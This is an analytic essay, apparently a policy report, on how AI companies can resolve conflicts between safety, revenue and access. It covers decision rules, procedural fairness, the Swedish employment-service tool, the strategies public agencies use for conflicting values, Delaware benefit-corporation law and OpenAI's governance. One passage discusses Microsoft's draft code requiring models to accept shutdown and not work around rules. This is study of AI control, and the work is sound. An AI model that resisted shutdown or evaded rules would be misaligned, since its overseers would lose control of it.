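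**Supervaluationism** deals with vague words such as "risk" or "fairness". Philosophers call each reasonable way of making a vague word precise a "sharpening". If S is the set of sharpenings, then:

x is determinately better than y if x is better than y on every sharpening s in S

The company can rule out an option only if it loses under every definition of risk. If risk means expected harm, the eight-week delay beats the vetted release, because the two are equally risky and the delay costs less and serves more people. If risk means worst-case harm, the vetted release stays in, because it is safer than the eight-week delay (a risk score of 3 against 4). The 16-week delay loses under both definitions, so the company can drop it without first agreeing on what risk means.

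**Maximality** is Amartya Sen's standard that a chosen option be no worse than any other. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997), he distinguished it from optimality, which requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative. For a set of options X:

M(X) = the options x in X for which no y in X is better than x

David Gray's lecture *Optimization and Maximization* gives the example of choosing between saving a life, winning a sum of money and winning a larger sum. Someone who can't rank saving a life against winning either sum has no optimal option. They can still rule out the smaller sum because it is worse than the larger one, which leaves saving the life and winning the larger sum as the maximal options.

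The three rules work together. Dominance compares options on a given definition, supervaluationism checks whether the result holds on other definitions, and maximality keeps every option that no other option has beaten. The approach has a precedent in health care. *Committing to Priorities* (Herlitz, 2018) proposed first excluding any option that is worse than another and not better in any relevant dimension, then choosing among the rest by some other method.

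If the parties to the release dispute agree that risk means expected harm, the only options left are to release now or to delay for eight weeks. The delay would reduce expected harm from 5 to 2, but it would cost $40m and lose 31% of user-weeks. The value dispute is whether that reduction is worth the losses, and none of the rules can settle it. If the parties cannot agree on what risk means, the vetted release also remains an option.

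A technical fix could narrow the gap. Suppose that hiring more testers would let the company finish the same tests in four weeks, forgoing $20m and serving 85% of user-weeks. This option would dominate the eight-week delay, but releasing now would still cost less and cause more harm. The company should apply the elimination rules again whenever it finds a fix, because the fix creates a new option.

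### Six conditions for a fair procedure

The company could toss a coin between the remaining options, since none of them is worse than another under the rules. De Fine Licht objects that people affected by an important decision are owed a better justification. Repeated random choices can also undermine each other. A company that chose at random every month might delay a model for tests and then release it before the tests finished, losing both revenue and the safety benefit of the tests.

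He relies instead on what the philosopher John Rawls called pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is just because a fair procedure produced it. People first deliberate and then vote, or combine their views in some other way. De Fine Licht looked for the least controversial conditions, on which theories of procedural justice and institutions' actual practices overlap most, and arrived at six:

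1. **Publicity.** The public can see the decision and the reasons for it.
2. **Relevance.** Participants rely on evidence and on reasons that all parties have grounds to accept, and do not merely appeal to self-interest.
3. **Inclusion.** Everyone with a stake can take part, and the organisers seek out groups that institutions usually overlook.
4. **Fair cooperation.** Participants respect each other and look for common ground. People who are new to AI or to this kind of argument get help.
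5. **Appeal and revision.** People can challenge the decision, and the institution can change it in response to new evidence or better arguments.
6. **Enforcement.** Some body makes sure that the institution meets the other conditions.

Relevance is probably the hardest of these for a company. Sales staff could not cite their bonuses as a reason to oppose a delay, but they could argue that customers need the model or that the lost $40m would have paid for research. A strict chair might reject even the research argument as the company's self-interest, and a lenient one would let people present almost any private interest as a public benefit. A company should therefore decide before a dispute begins which commercial reasons count.

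### The Swedish Public Employment Service

De Fine Licht applied his framework to a tool that Sweden's Public Employment Service uses to help decide which jobseekers can join a support programme called Prepare and Match. A neural network, a type of model whose reasoning is hard to follow, estimates each person's chance of finding work within six months. The tool combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed, then recommends minor help, the programme or more intensive support. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but they are instructed to follow the tool in most cases and must contact a special group to overrule a negative recommendation.

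Swedish law requires a public agency to give clear reasons for a decision that significantly affects someone. Jobseekers receive a list of four factors, which another program produces by approximating the network's logic. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, note that this technique can give different explanations for the same prediction. The tool also always lists the length of unemployment first, even when other factors may have mattered more. Berman and colleagues doubt that such explanations satisfy the law.

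The agency had also tested a linear model, which is easier to interpret because it adds up the separate effect of each factor. It was 66% accurate, against 68% for the neural network. That difference means about 2,000 more correct assessments in every 100,000. Neither model is worse on every count, since the neural network is more accurate and the linear model is easier to explain. De Fine Licht treats the conflict as fundamental because efficiency and legality are both among the six core values of Swedish public administration, which are not ranked.

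He then suggests that maximality might favour the linear model, because the network's small advantage in accuracy does not make up for its weaknesses on legality and democracy, though he adds that the decision is not clear-cut. The rule does not support this suggestion, because the network is still better on one criterion, and calling that advantage too small means weighing accuracy against legality and democracy. An institution at this point should admit that it has a value dispute and take it to the procedure.

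In this case a technical fix may have made that unnecessary. The agency had tested another fairly interpretable model, which combined a decision tree with six linear models and was 74% accurate. Berman and colleagues therefore found no apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the percentages may not be fully comparable, because the simpler models predicted how long someone would be unemployed, while the network predicted whether they would find work within six months. De Fine Licht concludes that his framework might have led the agency to the 74% model, but that the result would depend on the deliberation.

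He also mentions that one possible reason to keep the network is that the government had told agencies to adopt AI, and simple models might not count as AI. A jobseeker seems to have little reason to accept this, so it seems to conflict with his own relevance condition.

The case also shows why step 1 needs care. According to Berman and colleagues, a system that assessed every jobseeker as needing support would have been 82% accurate, because most jobseekers do not find work within six months. The deployed tool scored lower partly because the agency set its thresholds to fit a budget and participant targets, so the accuracy figure reflects a decision about how much help to offer. De Fine Licht also gives caseworkers' accuracy at predicting long-term unemployment as 10%, which makes them look much worse than they were. In the earlier study, 10% was the share of long-term cases that caseworkers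 correctly identified. The linear model identified about 60%, but raised false alarms about 15% of the time, compared with 3% for caseworkers.

A better model would not settle what counts as fair. Among people who stayed unemployed, the tool classified 87% of those with disabilities as needing support, but only 62% of those without. Among people who found work, it wrongly classified about 79% of those with disabilities and 28% of those without as needing support. When groups differ in how often they find work, no tool can meet every common definition of fairness at once, so someone has to choose between them. De Fine Licht proposes a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, unions, employers and experts, which would hold public hearings and publish its minutes.

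The agency had no such committee when it introduced the tool. De Fine Licht applied the framework afterwards, so the case is evidence that the steps can organise a real dispute, but not that the people affected would accept the outcome. He calls for studies of how the framework works in practice.

Appeal and enforcement depend on good records, because nobody can properly review a decision without knowing which version is the real one. This later became a problem at the same agency. In June 2026 Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) severely criticised it for producing two versions of the same decision (*Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt*, 2026). In one type of case, the computer-generated version did not always contain the full reasons. The agency had also given the ombudsman internal versions from an older system that differed from those it sent to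 the people concerned. The criticism was about record-keeping, not the neural network.

### Giving each value a weight

A decision-maker could instead give each value a weight and add up the scores. This is a simple form of multi-criteria decision analysis. If wᵢ is the weight on criterion i, and the weights add up to one, the total score of option x is:

Score(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

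*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) applies this formula to two hypothetical medical systems. One scores 4 for accuracy, 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness, and the other scores 3, 4 and 4. If privacy and fairness have equal weights, the more accurate system ranks higher only when accuracy has more than about two-thirds of the total weight.

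The same method works for the release example. The safety score is ten minus the harm figure. The revenue score is ten if the company loses nothing and zero if it loses $80m, and the access score is ten if customers have the model for the full 26 weeks. Revenue and access each get half of the weight not given to safety.

| Weight on safety | Meaning of risk | Release now | Delay 8 weeks | Vetted customers only |
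|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expected harm | **7.50** | 6.98 | 5.13 |
| 60% | Expected harm | 7.00 | **7.18** | 5.70 |
| 50% | Worst-case harm | 5.50 | **5.98** | 4.63 |
| 80% | Worst-case harm | 2.80 | 5.99 | **6.05** |

Each of the three options ranks first under some combination of safety weight and definition of risk. Raising the weight on safety from 50% to 60% changes the result from release to delay, and so does redefining risk while keeping the weight at 50%.

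Weighting can still help the parties see how far apart they are. Using expected harm, the delay wins once safety has more than about 57% of the weight. If the sales staff would give safety 60% and the safety staff would give it 75%, both favour the delay and don't need to agree on a number. If one group is below 57% and the other above it, they know they have to settle whether safety should get more than that share.

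The formula cannot supply the right weights, and a total such as 7.18 looks more precise than the judgements behind it. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance* acknowledges both problems and warns that values that are easy to measure may crowd out others, such as dignity. It recommends first excluding any option that violates a minimum standard for values such as dignity or justice, and then adding up the scores, because otherwise enough revenue could compensate for any violation. A single score also conceals incommensurability, and Herlitz considers replacing one-dimensional measures for that reason. Weighting therefore suits people who broadly agree on what matters and want to test how sensitive their choice is.

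### Tilting the result before the deliberation starts

Whoever prepares the options and definitions can influence the outcome while appearing neutral. Suppose the chief executive wants an immediate release and leaves the eight-week delay off the list. The 16-week delay then stays on the list because no other option dominates it, and immediate release looks attractive beside an option that costs $80m.

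Opponents of a release can add criteria to keep almost any option in contention, because an option survives the dominance test if it is best on even one criterion. For example, they could save the 16-week delay by adding "time for outside security teams to prepare", even though the harm figures already include that benefit.

Definitions matter just as much. An analyst who defines risk as expected harm in step 1 removes the vetted release before anyone has discussed it. Any definition that gives the worst case even a little weight would keep it. Supervaluationism offers some protection because it removes an option only if that option loses on every reasonable definition, but somebody still decides which definitions are reasonable. Wasserman (2024) examines a similar problem in health care, where the way an institution identifies eligible options determines what people can deliberate about.

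Even when nobody is trying to manipulate the process, methods that eliminate options and then apply a second criterion can violate a principle called Basic Contraction Consistency, as Herlitz (2019) shows in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*. The principle is that the right choice from a long list should still be the right choice after other options are removed.

The release example can violate this principle. Suppose the company defines risk as expected harm and chooses the remaining option that would provide the best early feedback from users. A release to vetted customers would provide the best feedback, a full release the next best, and a delay none. When all the options are available, the eight-week delay eliminates the vetted release but then loses to the full release on feedback. If the testers become unavailable and the eight-week delay is no longer possible,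 the vetted release is no longer eliminated, and it wins. The company has switched from a full release to a restricted one because it lost an option it was not going to choose.

Herlitz suggests limiting which second criteria are allowed. In this example, it would be enough to require that the second criterion never rank an eliminated option above the one that eliminated it.

Weighted scores can have a similar flaw. In the table above, the 16-week delay's $80m loss sets the bottom of the revenue scale. If the company drops that option and makes $60m the new bottom, the eight-week delay's score at a 60% safety weight falls from 7.18 to 6.85, and releasing now ranks first with 7.00.

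As practical defences, each party should be able to add options and propose definitions, and the company should publish its reason for each elimination. It should also fix the scales and any tie-breaking criterion before it sees the final list. If someone proposes a new option later, the company should repeat the elimination.

### Deciding who takes part

A fair procedure may only shift the dispute to who is included. De Fine Licht concedes that identifying "all stakeholders" is difficult. For a public agency, he wants a balance between the people who use its services, those who contribute to them and those who work there. A general-purpose AI model could affect almost anyone, so its developer has no obvious way to decide whom to include. If the participants vote at the end, the allocation of seats affects the result much as the weights in a formula would. A committee with five safety specialists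 and four sales managers may well reach a different decision from one with the numbers reversed.

A fair procedure can produce a bad decision. Charlton and DiStefano warn in *The ethical canary* that procedural approaches to setting health care priorities may not give a definite answer and may not be enough to ensure a just outcome. A committee could meet all six of de Fine Licht's conditions and still approve a release that most people would consider reckless.

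Moving the dispute can still be worthwhile, because people can agree on the seats before they know which model the committee will consider, when it is harder to predict which allocation would favour them. The procedure also does not have to settle everything. Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, argues that accepting incommensurability lets an institution keep substantive criteria while giving decision processes a significant role. For example, a company could set a level of harm that no vote may approve and let the committee choose among the options below it. Someone still has to set that level, preferably a body that does not profit from the release.

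De Fine Licht's framework leaves open who can make an institution begin the process. In the release example, the outside groups would have a right to take part in the deliberation, but only after the company had decided to hold it. Deliberation also takes time, and as Sen points out, people may have to choose before they have finished judging. If the company keeps the model off the market while a committee deliberates for eight weeks, it incurs the full cost of the eight-week delay, and no testing gets done unless the testers work in the meantime. The procedure therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens to the model until then.

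## Choosing whether to separate, alternate, rank or combine the competing values

A company that settles one release dispute will probably face a similar one at its next release. Full deliberation every time is slow, so the company also needs a standing arrangement for how much attention each value gets between disputes. Public bodies have long had this problem. A police force, for example, has to control crime and respect people's liberty every day, and public administration researchers have catalogued how such bodies cope.

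### Seven ways to hold conflicting values

The conventional approach is balancing, in which officials consider all the values together and give up some of one to get more of another. Cost-benefit analysis is the clearest example, because it expresses every value in money and looks for the best total. Thacher and Rein (2004), in *Managing Value Conflict in Public Policy*, argued that balancing is only one strategy among several, and that others can be just as rational when values have no common measure. They identified three in crime, retirement and refugee policy:

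- **Firewalls** give each value to a separate organisation, department or person.
- **Cycling** means pursuing one value for a time and then another.
- **Casuistry** means deciding each case by comparing it with earlier ones.

Stewart (2006), in *Value Conflict and Policy Change*, added three more:

- **Bias** ranks one value above the others as a standing policy.
- **Incrementalism** shifts the emphasis towards one value in small steps.
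- **Hybridisation** keeps policies based on different values side by side in one organisation.

In *Value-Based Governance*, De Graaf (2025) reviewed the evidence on when the six strategies described by Stewart and by Thacher and Rein work, drawing on eleven studies, four of which he wrote or co-wrote. The studies are a reasonable guide to how each strategy can fail, but there are too few to establish how often each does.

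An organisation can also adopt any of these strategies for a bad reason. *The Values of the Management of Value Conflict* (2024) points out that researchers present the strategies both as ways to serve the common interest and as tools for getting past opposition. For example, a chief executive might create a separate safety department to protect its independence or to avoid hearing its concerns.

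An AI company that used balancing would have one committee weigh harm, revenue and access at every release. This suits a committee whose members broadly agree on the weights. If they don't, a small change in the weights can reverse the result, as it did in the earlier scoring example.

### Separating the values

Firewalls give each value a committed defender and give staff a clear job. According to de Graaf, they work best when the tasks are well defined and each unit has an established professional approach to them. They work badly when the values are too closely connected. The public wants police officers to think about liberty while controlling crime, so a separate liberty department would not be enough.

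In an AI company, a firewall could mean a safety unit with its own budget and the power to hold back a release, alongside a product unit that managers judge on revenue. But the conflict could return as soon as both units have to deal with the same model.

Three US regulators provide a test of separation. Each had a dual mandate (a legal duty to pursue two aims that can conflict), and in each case the government separated the aims or dropped one.

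The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics argued that its interest in a growing industry was weakening its rules on radiation and reactor design. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and nuclear research and development to another agency.

The NRC had no duty to promote reactors, but it began with the old commission's regulatory staff. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny investigated the accident and found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants and that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. The NRC made many of its best-known safety improvements after the accident, including stricter training requirements for reactor operators.

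Supporters of nuclear power came to think that the split had left nobody at the NRC to speak for the technology's benefits. US utilities ordered few reactors after the 1970s, although rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain much of that. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The separation had lasted about fifty years, which fits De Graaf's warning that institutions can rarely insulate themselves permanently from the values they try to shed.

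The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar duty both to promote aviation and to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and later that year Congress removed the promotional duty. The legislators who negotiated the final text mainly wanted to remove the public perception of a conflict. They explained that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions.

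US airlines became much safer, with no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But flying had been getting safer for decades, and airlines had also begun sharing more data about near misses, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the change in the law.

The FAA no longer had a duty to promote aviation, but it still depended on Boeing for expertise, and relied on the company's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In 2020 a House of Representatives committee reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request.

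The Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs. It was one of the US government's largest sources of revenue apart from taxes, which gave it a reason to keep drilling on schedule. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the service into three bodies, one each for revenue, leasing and safety.

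After the split, safety inspectors no longer worked for an agency that also collected revenue. The department also introduced stricter rules on well design and made operators adopt safety management programmes. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement, and was still using investigation policies from before the disaster.

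These histories suggest that separation removes one reason for a regulator to be lenient, but doesn't supply expertise, money or new attitudes. It's unclear from them how much separation achieved, because each reform followed a disaster that also brought more attention to safety. The FAA's experience is probably the most relevant to an AI company. A safety unit that depends on the product team for test results and computing power will struggle to contradict that team, even if the two are formally separate.

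Adding more separate bodies can also leave the people they oversee to resolve conflicts between their demands. For *Competing Public Values* (2009), Steenhuisen studied three Dutch infrastructure companies and met about 150 people who worked in or around such industries. Different bodies oversaw prices, safety, service quality and competition, and each could pursue its own objective at the expense of the others. Even when each objective was reasonable, the companies had to meet all of them together. If an AI company requires separate approval from its safety, privacy, security and legal teams, the engineers preparing a release may end up deciding unofficially which team's demands to take less seriously.

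### Alternating between the values

Cycling between values avoids the paralysis that can result from pursuing two conflicting aims at once. Police departments often concentrate on crime control until complaints build up, then turn to community relations until people worry about crime again. Concentrating on one aim can also produce new ideas. At best, an organisation makes progress on both values over time, which de Graaf calls "spiraling".

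When an institution alternates between values, each phase can at worst undo the work of the one before. If an AI company spends one quarter launching products and the next fixing safety problems, its engineers might spend the second quarter repairing what they rushed in the first. Alternating therefore suits reversible harms. If a company releases a model's weights and then discovers that the model helps people make weapons, a later safety phase can't get the weights back.

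In Thacher and Rein's account, a phase lasts until resistance to it becomes strong enough to end it. At an AI company, that could mean waiting for an accident or a large financial loss. It would be safer to set the date of the change in advance, or to name a trigger such as a certain number of serious incidents.

Incrementalism also spreads a decision over time, but moves steadily in one direction. It suits technically complex problems that people lack information about, and small steps provoke less opposition than a sudden change. In *Managing Value Conflicts in Public Innovation*, Meijer and De Jong (2019) studied two technology projects in the Netherlands and concluded that continued high-level deliberation can hinder innovation, while local experiments may help people learn about a value conflict.

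A staged release applies this approach to AI. A company might give a model to 100 customers, then 10,000, then everyone, and check for harm at each stage. But each step can look minor compared with the one before, so nobody may ever decide whether a full release is acceptable. The company could avoid this by naming a stage that the model can't pass without a new decision. Staff who oppose a gradual change may also carry on as before, according to De Graaf. For example, a product team could treat each new safety check as a formality.

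### Ranking the values

With a fixed ranking, staff know which value comes first and outsiders know what to expect. But the ranking can do serious harm when an organisation applies it without exceptions.

De Graaf's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. After a criminal gang exploited the benefits system, Dutch politicians made preventing fraud the overriding aim. From January 2014, a parent who made any mistake in a claim could be required to repay the whole benefit, and the law made no exception for hardship. Between 2013 and 2019, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant backgrounds. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

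Years earlier, in September 2014, a member of the benefits management team had sent colleagues examples of the "painful outcomes". The team leader was troubled but felt unable to help the parents, and lawyers advised that everything was legal. A proposal to soften the policy never reached the minister. Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court almost always ruled against them. Because of the ranking, people at every level believed they had no authority to consider fairness.

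Microsoft has proposed a fixed ranking of priorities for the AI models it develops itself. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

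The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft has not yet trained models on it, so nobody knows how reliably they would follow the ranking.

There are good reasons to give a model a ranking like this. A model can face the same kind of conflict millions of times, often with nobody watching, and its developers can't be sure it would weigh the values well. If it stops when it should have continued, the usual harm is one unfinished task, which a person can restart. Under the ranking, people also decide the hard cases, because human control is mainly a rule about who decides.

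Requiring human control of an AI model does not determine which people should control it. A customer, Microsoft and a government could each give the model different instructions, and following any of them would be a form of human control. Microsoft invited public comments on its draft, but the company will decide what the final version says.

A board could not copy the ranking by replacing "human control" with "safety". Suppose a board's rule is that safety always comes first and revenue only breaks ties. In the release example, the board would have to choose the eight-week delay over an immediate release, because the delay has a lower expected harm. But cancelling the model would reduce its harm to zero, so the board would have to prefer that to the delay. A board that followed the rule strictly would release only models that prevent more harm than they cause. Directors would probably start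 to define "safe" more loosely, which would hide the value choice that the ranking was supposed to settle.

A floor, like the limit on harm suggested earlier for a committee's vote, is usually a better rule for a board. De Graaf lists this as a further strategy, in which an organisation guarantees a value a minimum level of attention without trying to maximise it. For example, a limit of 6 on worst-case harm would rule out the immediate release but allow the eight-week delay. The closest equivalent to Microsoft's ranking would be a rule that executives must obey a stop order from an authorised body, even when they think the order is mistaken.

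A body that ranks one value first can also compensate the people who lose by the decision. The Dutch authorities paid to insulate homes near Schiphol when they allowed the airport to expand. But compensation can be expensive to administer. In Groningen, where gas extraction caused earthquakes, administration cost another 74 cents for every euro that went to owners of damaged houses. An AI company could give customers a discount after a delay, but identifying and compensating everyone harmed by an unsafe model would be much harder.

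### Combining the values

In both casuistry and hybridisation, the same people have to keep every value in mind. With casuistry, a release committee would keep a record of earlier decisions and compare each new model with the most similar past case. If the company had delayed a model with similar test results, the sales staff would have to explain why this case was different. The method allows for individual circumstances and helps the committee learn, and an appeal body can use it too. But it takes time and depends on well-informed staff. It also gives little guidance on the first model with a new and dangerous ability, because no earlier case is close enough.

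Hybridisation is common in mission statements. The phrase "sustainable development", for example, combines environmental protection and economic growth. Everyone can support such an aim, but de Graaf notes that it may leave the officials who carry it out with little idea of how to balance the two. An AI company that promises to be both safe and commercially successful puts its product managers in the same position. Social enterprises, which pursue a social mission through a business, have had to find practical ways to deal with this problem.

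In the French enterprises that Battilana and colleagues studied, much of the conflict was about how the formerly unemployed workers should spend their time. An hour on the production line earned revenue and taught job skills, while an hour with a social worker could help someone find housing or write a CV. Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, reports that some social workers and commercial staff opposed each other so strongly that they risked paralysing their organisations.

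The "spaces of negotiation" described earlier combine a firewall with regular talks, in which the two groups discuss each trade-off until they agree. The comparison of enterprises can't rule out that well-run ones were more likely to hold such talks. The method also relies on both sides wanting an agreement. In a dispute over releasing a model, the side that prefers to delay can do so by continuing to talk.

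Battilana and Silvia Dorado found a more integrated approach at Los Andes, a Bolivian company that made small loans to poor entrepreneurs. Former bankers and former social workers had clashed at other lenders. Los Andes instead hired graduates with almost no work experience and trained them to care about both the client and the business. This was practical because every sound loan served both. Some AI work is similar, such as a test that makes a model both safer and more reliable for customers. But with an eight-week delay, the company loses revenue to reduce harm.

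*Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) follows Digital Divide Data, a social enterprise founded in Cambodia in 2001, through its first ten years. The study draws on 34 interviews, observations of board meetings and more than 3,000 documents. The company hired disadvantaged people to do data entry, helped pay for their education and prepared them for better jobs. By 2010 it had $2 million in revenue, covered its operating costs and employed 500 computer operators. More than 400 others had moved on to better-paid jobs.

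Its leaders changed the emphasis between the two missions several times:

1. From 2001 to 2004 they put the social mission first and hired many people with few skills. In October 2004 a new board member looked at the accounts and warned that the company would run out of cash in less than three months.
2. From 2005 to 2008 they concentrated on building a sustainable business, and began to look for recruits who were both disadvantaged and skilled. A review in 2008 found strong business results but little progress in spreading the company's model.
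3. In 2009 and 2010 they looked for ways to help more people, and obtained a grant to plan an office in Kenya.

Smith and Besharov argue that "guardrails" stopped each shift from going too far. The company had separate goals, accounts and senior roles for its two missions. It also had directors with experience of each mission and outside partners from business and the non-profit world. These arrangements gave someone the information and standing to object. Leaders also accepted that the missions conflicted but depended on each other, and people who cared about only one tended to leave. The shifts became shorter and less extreme over time.

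The guardrails did not protect everyone equally well. While the company focused on its business, its operators formed a union and complained of exploitation, and managers changed employment policies in response. The company existed to help these workers, yet they still needed their own way to object. People outside an AI company would have even less reason to rely on a safety department to represent them.

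The study covers one successful company, and one of the researchers was a friend of its founder. It doesn't show how many organisations had similar guardrails and failed. It is still useful evidence that an organisation can change its practices frequently without abandoning either aim, but there are three reasons to doubt that the result would apply to a leading AI company.

Digital Divide Data and leading AI companies differ most in their funding. Digital Divide Data received grants of $1 million each from the Skoll and Rockefeller foundations, so some of its outside funding supported its social mission. Investors in a leading AI company have put in billions and expect a return. The reversal of Altman's dismissal at OpenAI suggests that a few directors with safety experience may not be a strong enough guardrail.

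Digital Divide Data recovered after taking three years to discover that it had neglected its finances, but an AI company that neglected safety for that long might not be able to undo the damage. A social enterprise can also notice when it is running out of money or its trainees are not finding jobs. An AI company may not notice harm from its model, because the harm may fall on people with no connection to the company or be too rare to appear in its figures before a disaster.

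### A guide to choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether mistakes are reversible, whether the same people can pursue both values well, and how much the cases vary. For each situation, the table lists a suggested arrangement to try first and a sign that it is not working.

| Situation | Try first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| People broadly agree on the weights and can measure the effects | Balancing in one committee | Small changes in the weights keep reversing the result |
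| One value needs its own experts and tends to lose out | Separate units | The safety unit depends on the product team for its evidence |
| Staff can't pursue both aims at once, and mistakes are reversible | Cycling, with the date of each change set in advance | Only an accident or a financial crisis ends a phase |
| The facts are uncertain and a small trial is possible | Small steps | The trial reaches most users before anyone decides on a full release |
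| Some outcome is unacceptable at any price | A floor | Staff see harmful results but have no authority to make an exception |
| New cases often resemble earlier ones | Casuistry | Similar cases get different results, and nobody can explain why |
| Each side needs the other's cooperation | Separate roles with regular negotiation | Talks continue past the deadline, or the same side always gives way |

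Most institutions will need more than one of these arrangements. For release decisions, an AI company could set a minimum safety standard for severe harm, give its safety unit independent testers, and require the safety and product units to negotiate over any model that meets the standard. It could then release the model in stages to learn more about harms that it can still reverse.

The negotiation needs a deadline, and someone has to settle the dispute if the two units miss it. If that person is a chief executive whose investors are waiting for the launch, both units will know from the start which side is likely to win. The outcome therefore depends a lot on who can overrule the chief executive.

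## Giving a board, trust or foundation power over commercial decisions

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, which can overrule the chief executive, so investors who want a launch can replace directors who keep delaying it. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust weaken investors' control because they choose directors instead. Whether this changes a release decision depends on what the law lets directors do, who can remove them, and whether staff and investors would accept the decision.

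### What Delaware law asks of directors

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Section 365 of the state's corporation law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

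The law doesn't weight or rank the three interests. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. In the release example, a board that studied the test results would be safe from liability if it voted for the eight-week delay, even though the delay costs $40m. It would almost certainly also be safe if it voted to release at once, because sensible people could approve of either choice. The directors would risk liability only if they never looked at the results, or if one of them had a private deal with a waiting customer. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest for this purpose, so a director who stood to make a fortune from the launch through their shares could still vote.

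Directors of an ordinary company can delay a dangerous product, but they are expected to justify the delay in terms of shareholders' long-term interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation do not need that justification. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says they have "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of deploying a system, and explains that the company did not think this latitude was enough.

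Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a private company, the plaintiffs need at least 2% of the shares between them. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2m worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the threshold. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, put the expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30bn. Plaintiffs now need only $2m worth, or about 22,500 shares at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

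Customers, employees and people harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. A shareholder could in principle complain that the board neglected safety, but someone with $2m in the company seems more likely to complain about lost profit. Since 2020, Delaware has also let a company give up the legal form if the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approves, unless the charter requires more.

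So the law allows a safety-first decision without requiring one, and much depends on who the directors are.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit had full legal control of the business, and no investor could vote its members out. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Many of the staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86bn.

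The directors could have held out and kept control of the company, but nearly all of its employees might have left.

Accounts of why the board dismissed Altman differ. The law firm WilmerHale, whose independent review found a breakdown in trust, did not attribute the dismissal to concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She and Altman had also quarrelled personally, and he had tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

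The review's account and Toner's are closer than they look, because a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety can't oversee safety, whether or not any particular model is dangerous.

For someone designing a veto, why the decision failed matters more than why the directors made it. One explanation is that the directors told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement and gave staff almost no reasons, so nobody outside the boardroom could judge whether they were right. If that was the main problem, a board that explained itself and had a credible successor ready might have succeeded. The other explanation is that staff and investors had too much money at stake and would have revolted whatever reasons the board gave. Both probably contributed. Better procedure takes little effort and is worth having, but it wouldn't have reduced the financial stakes.

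### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its non-profit with shares in the business but without control of it. The company dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They had leverage because the non-profit's assets were charitable, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the commercial business became a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the equity. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on conditions that included these:

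- The Foundation can remove the commercial company's directors as well as appoint them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even for a model that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.
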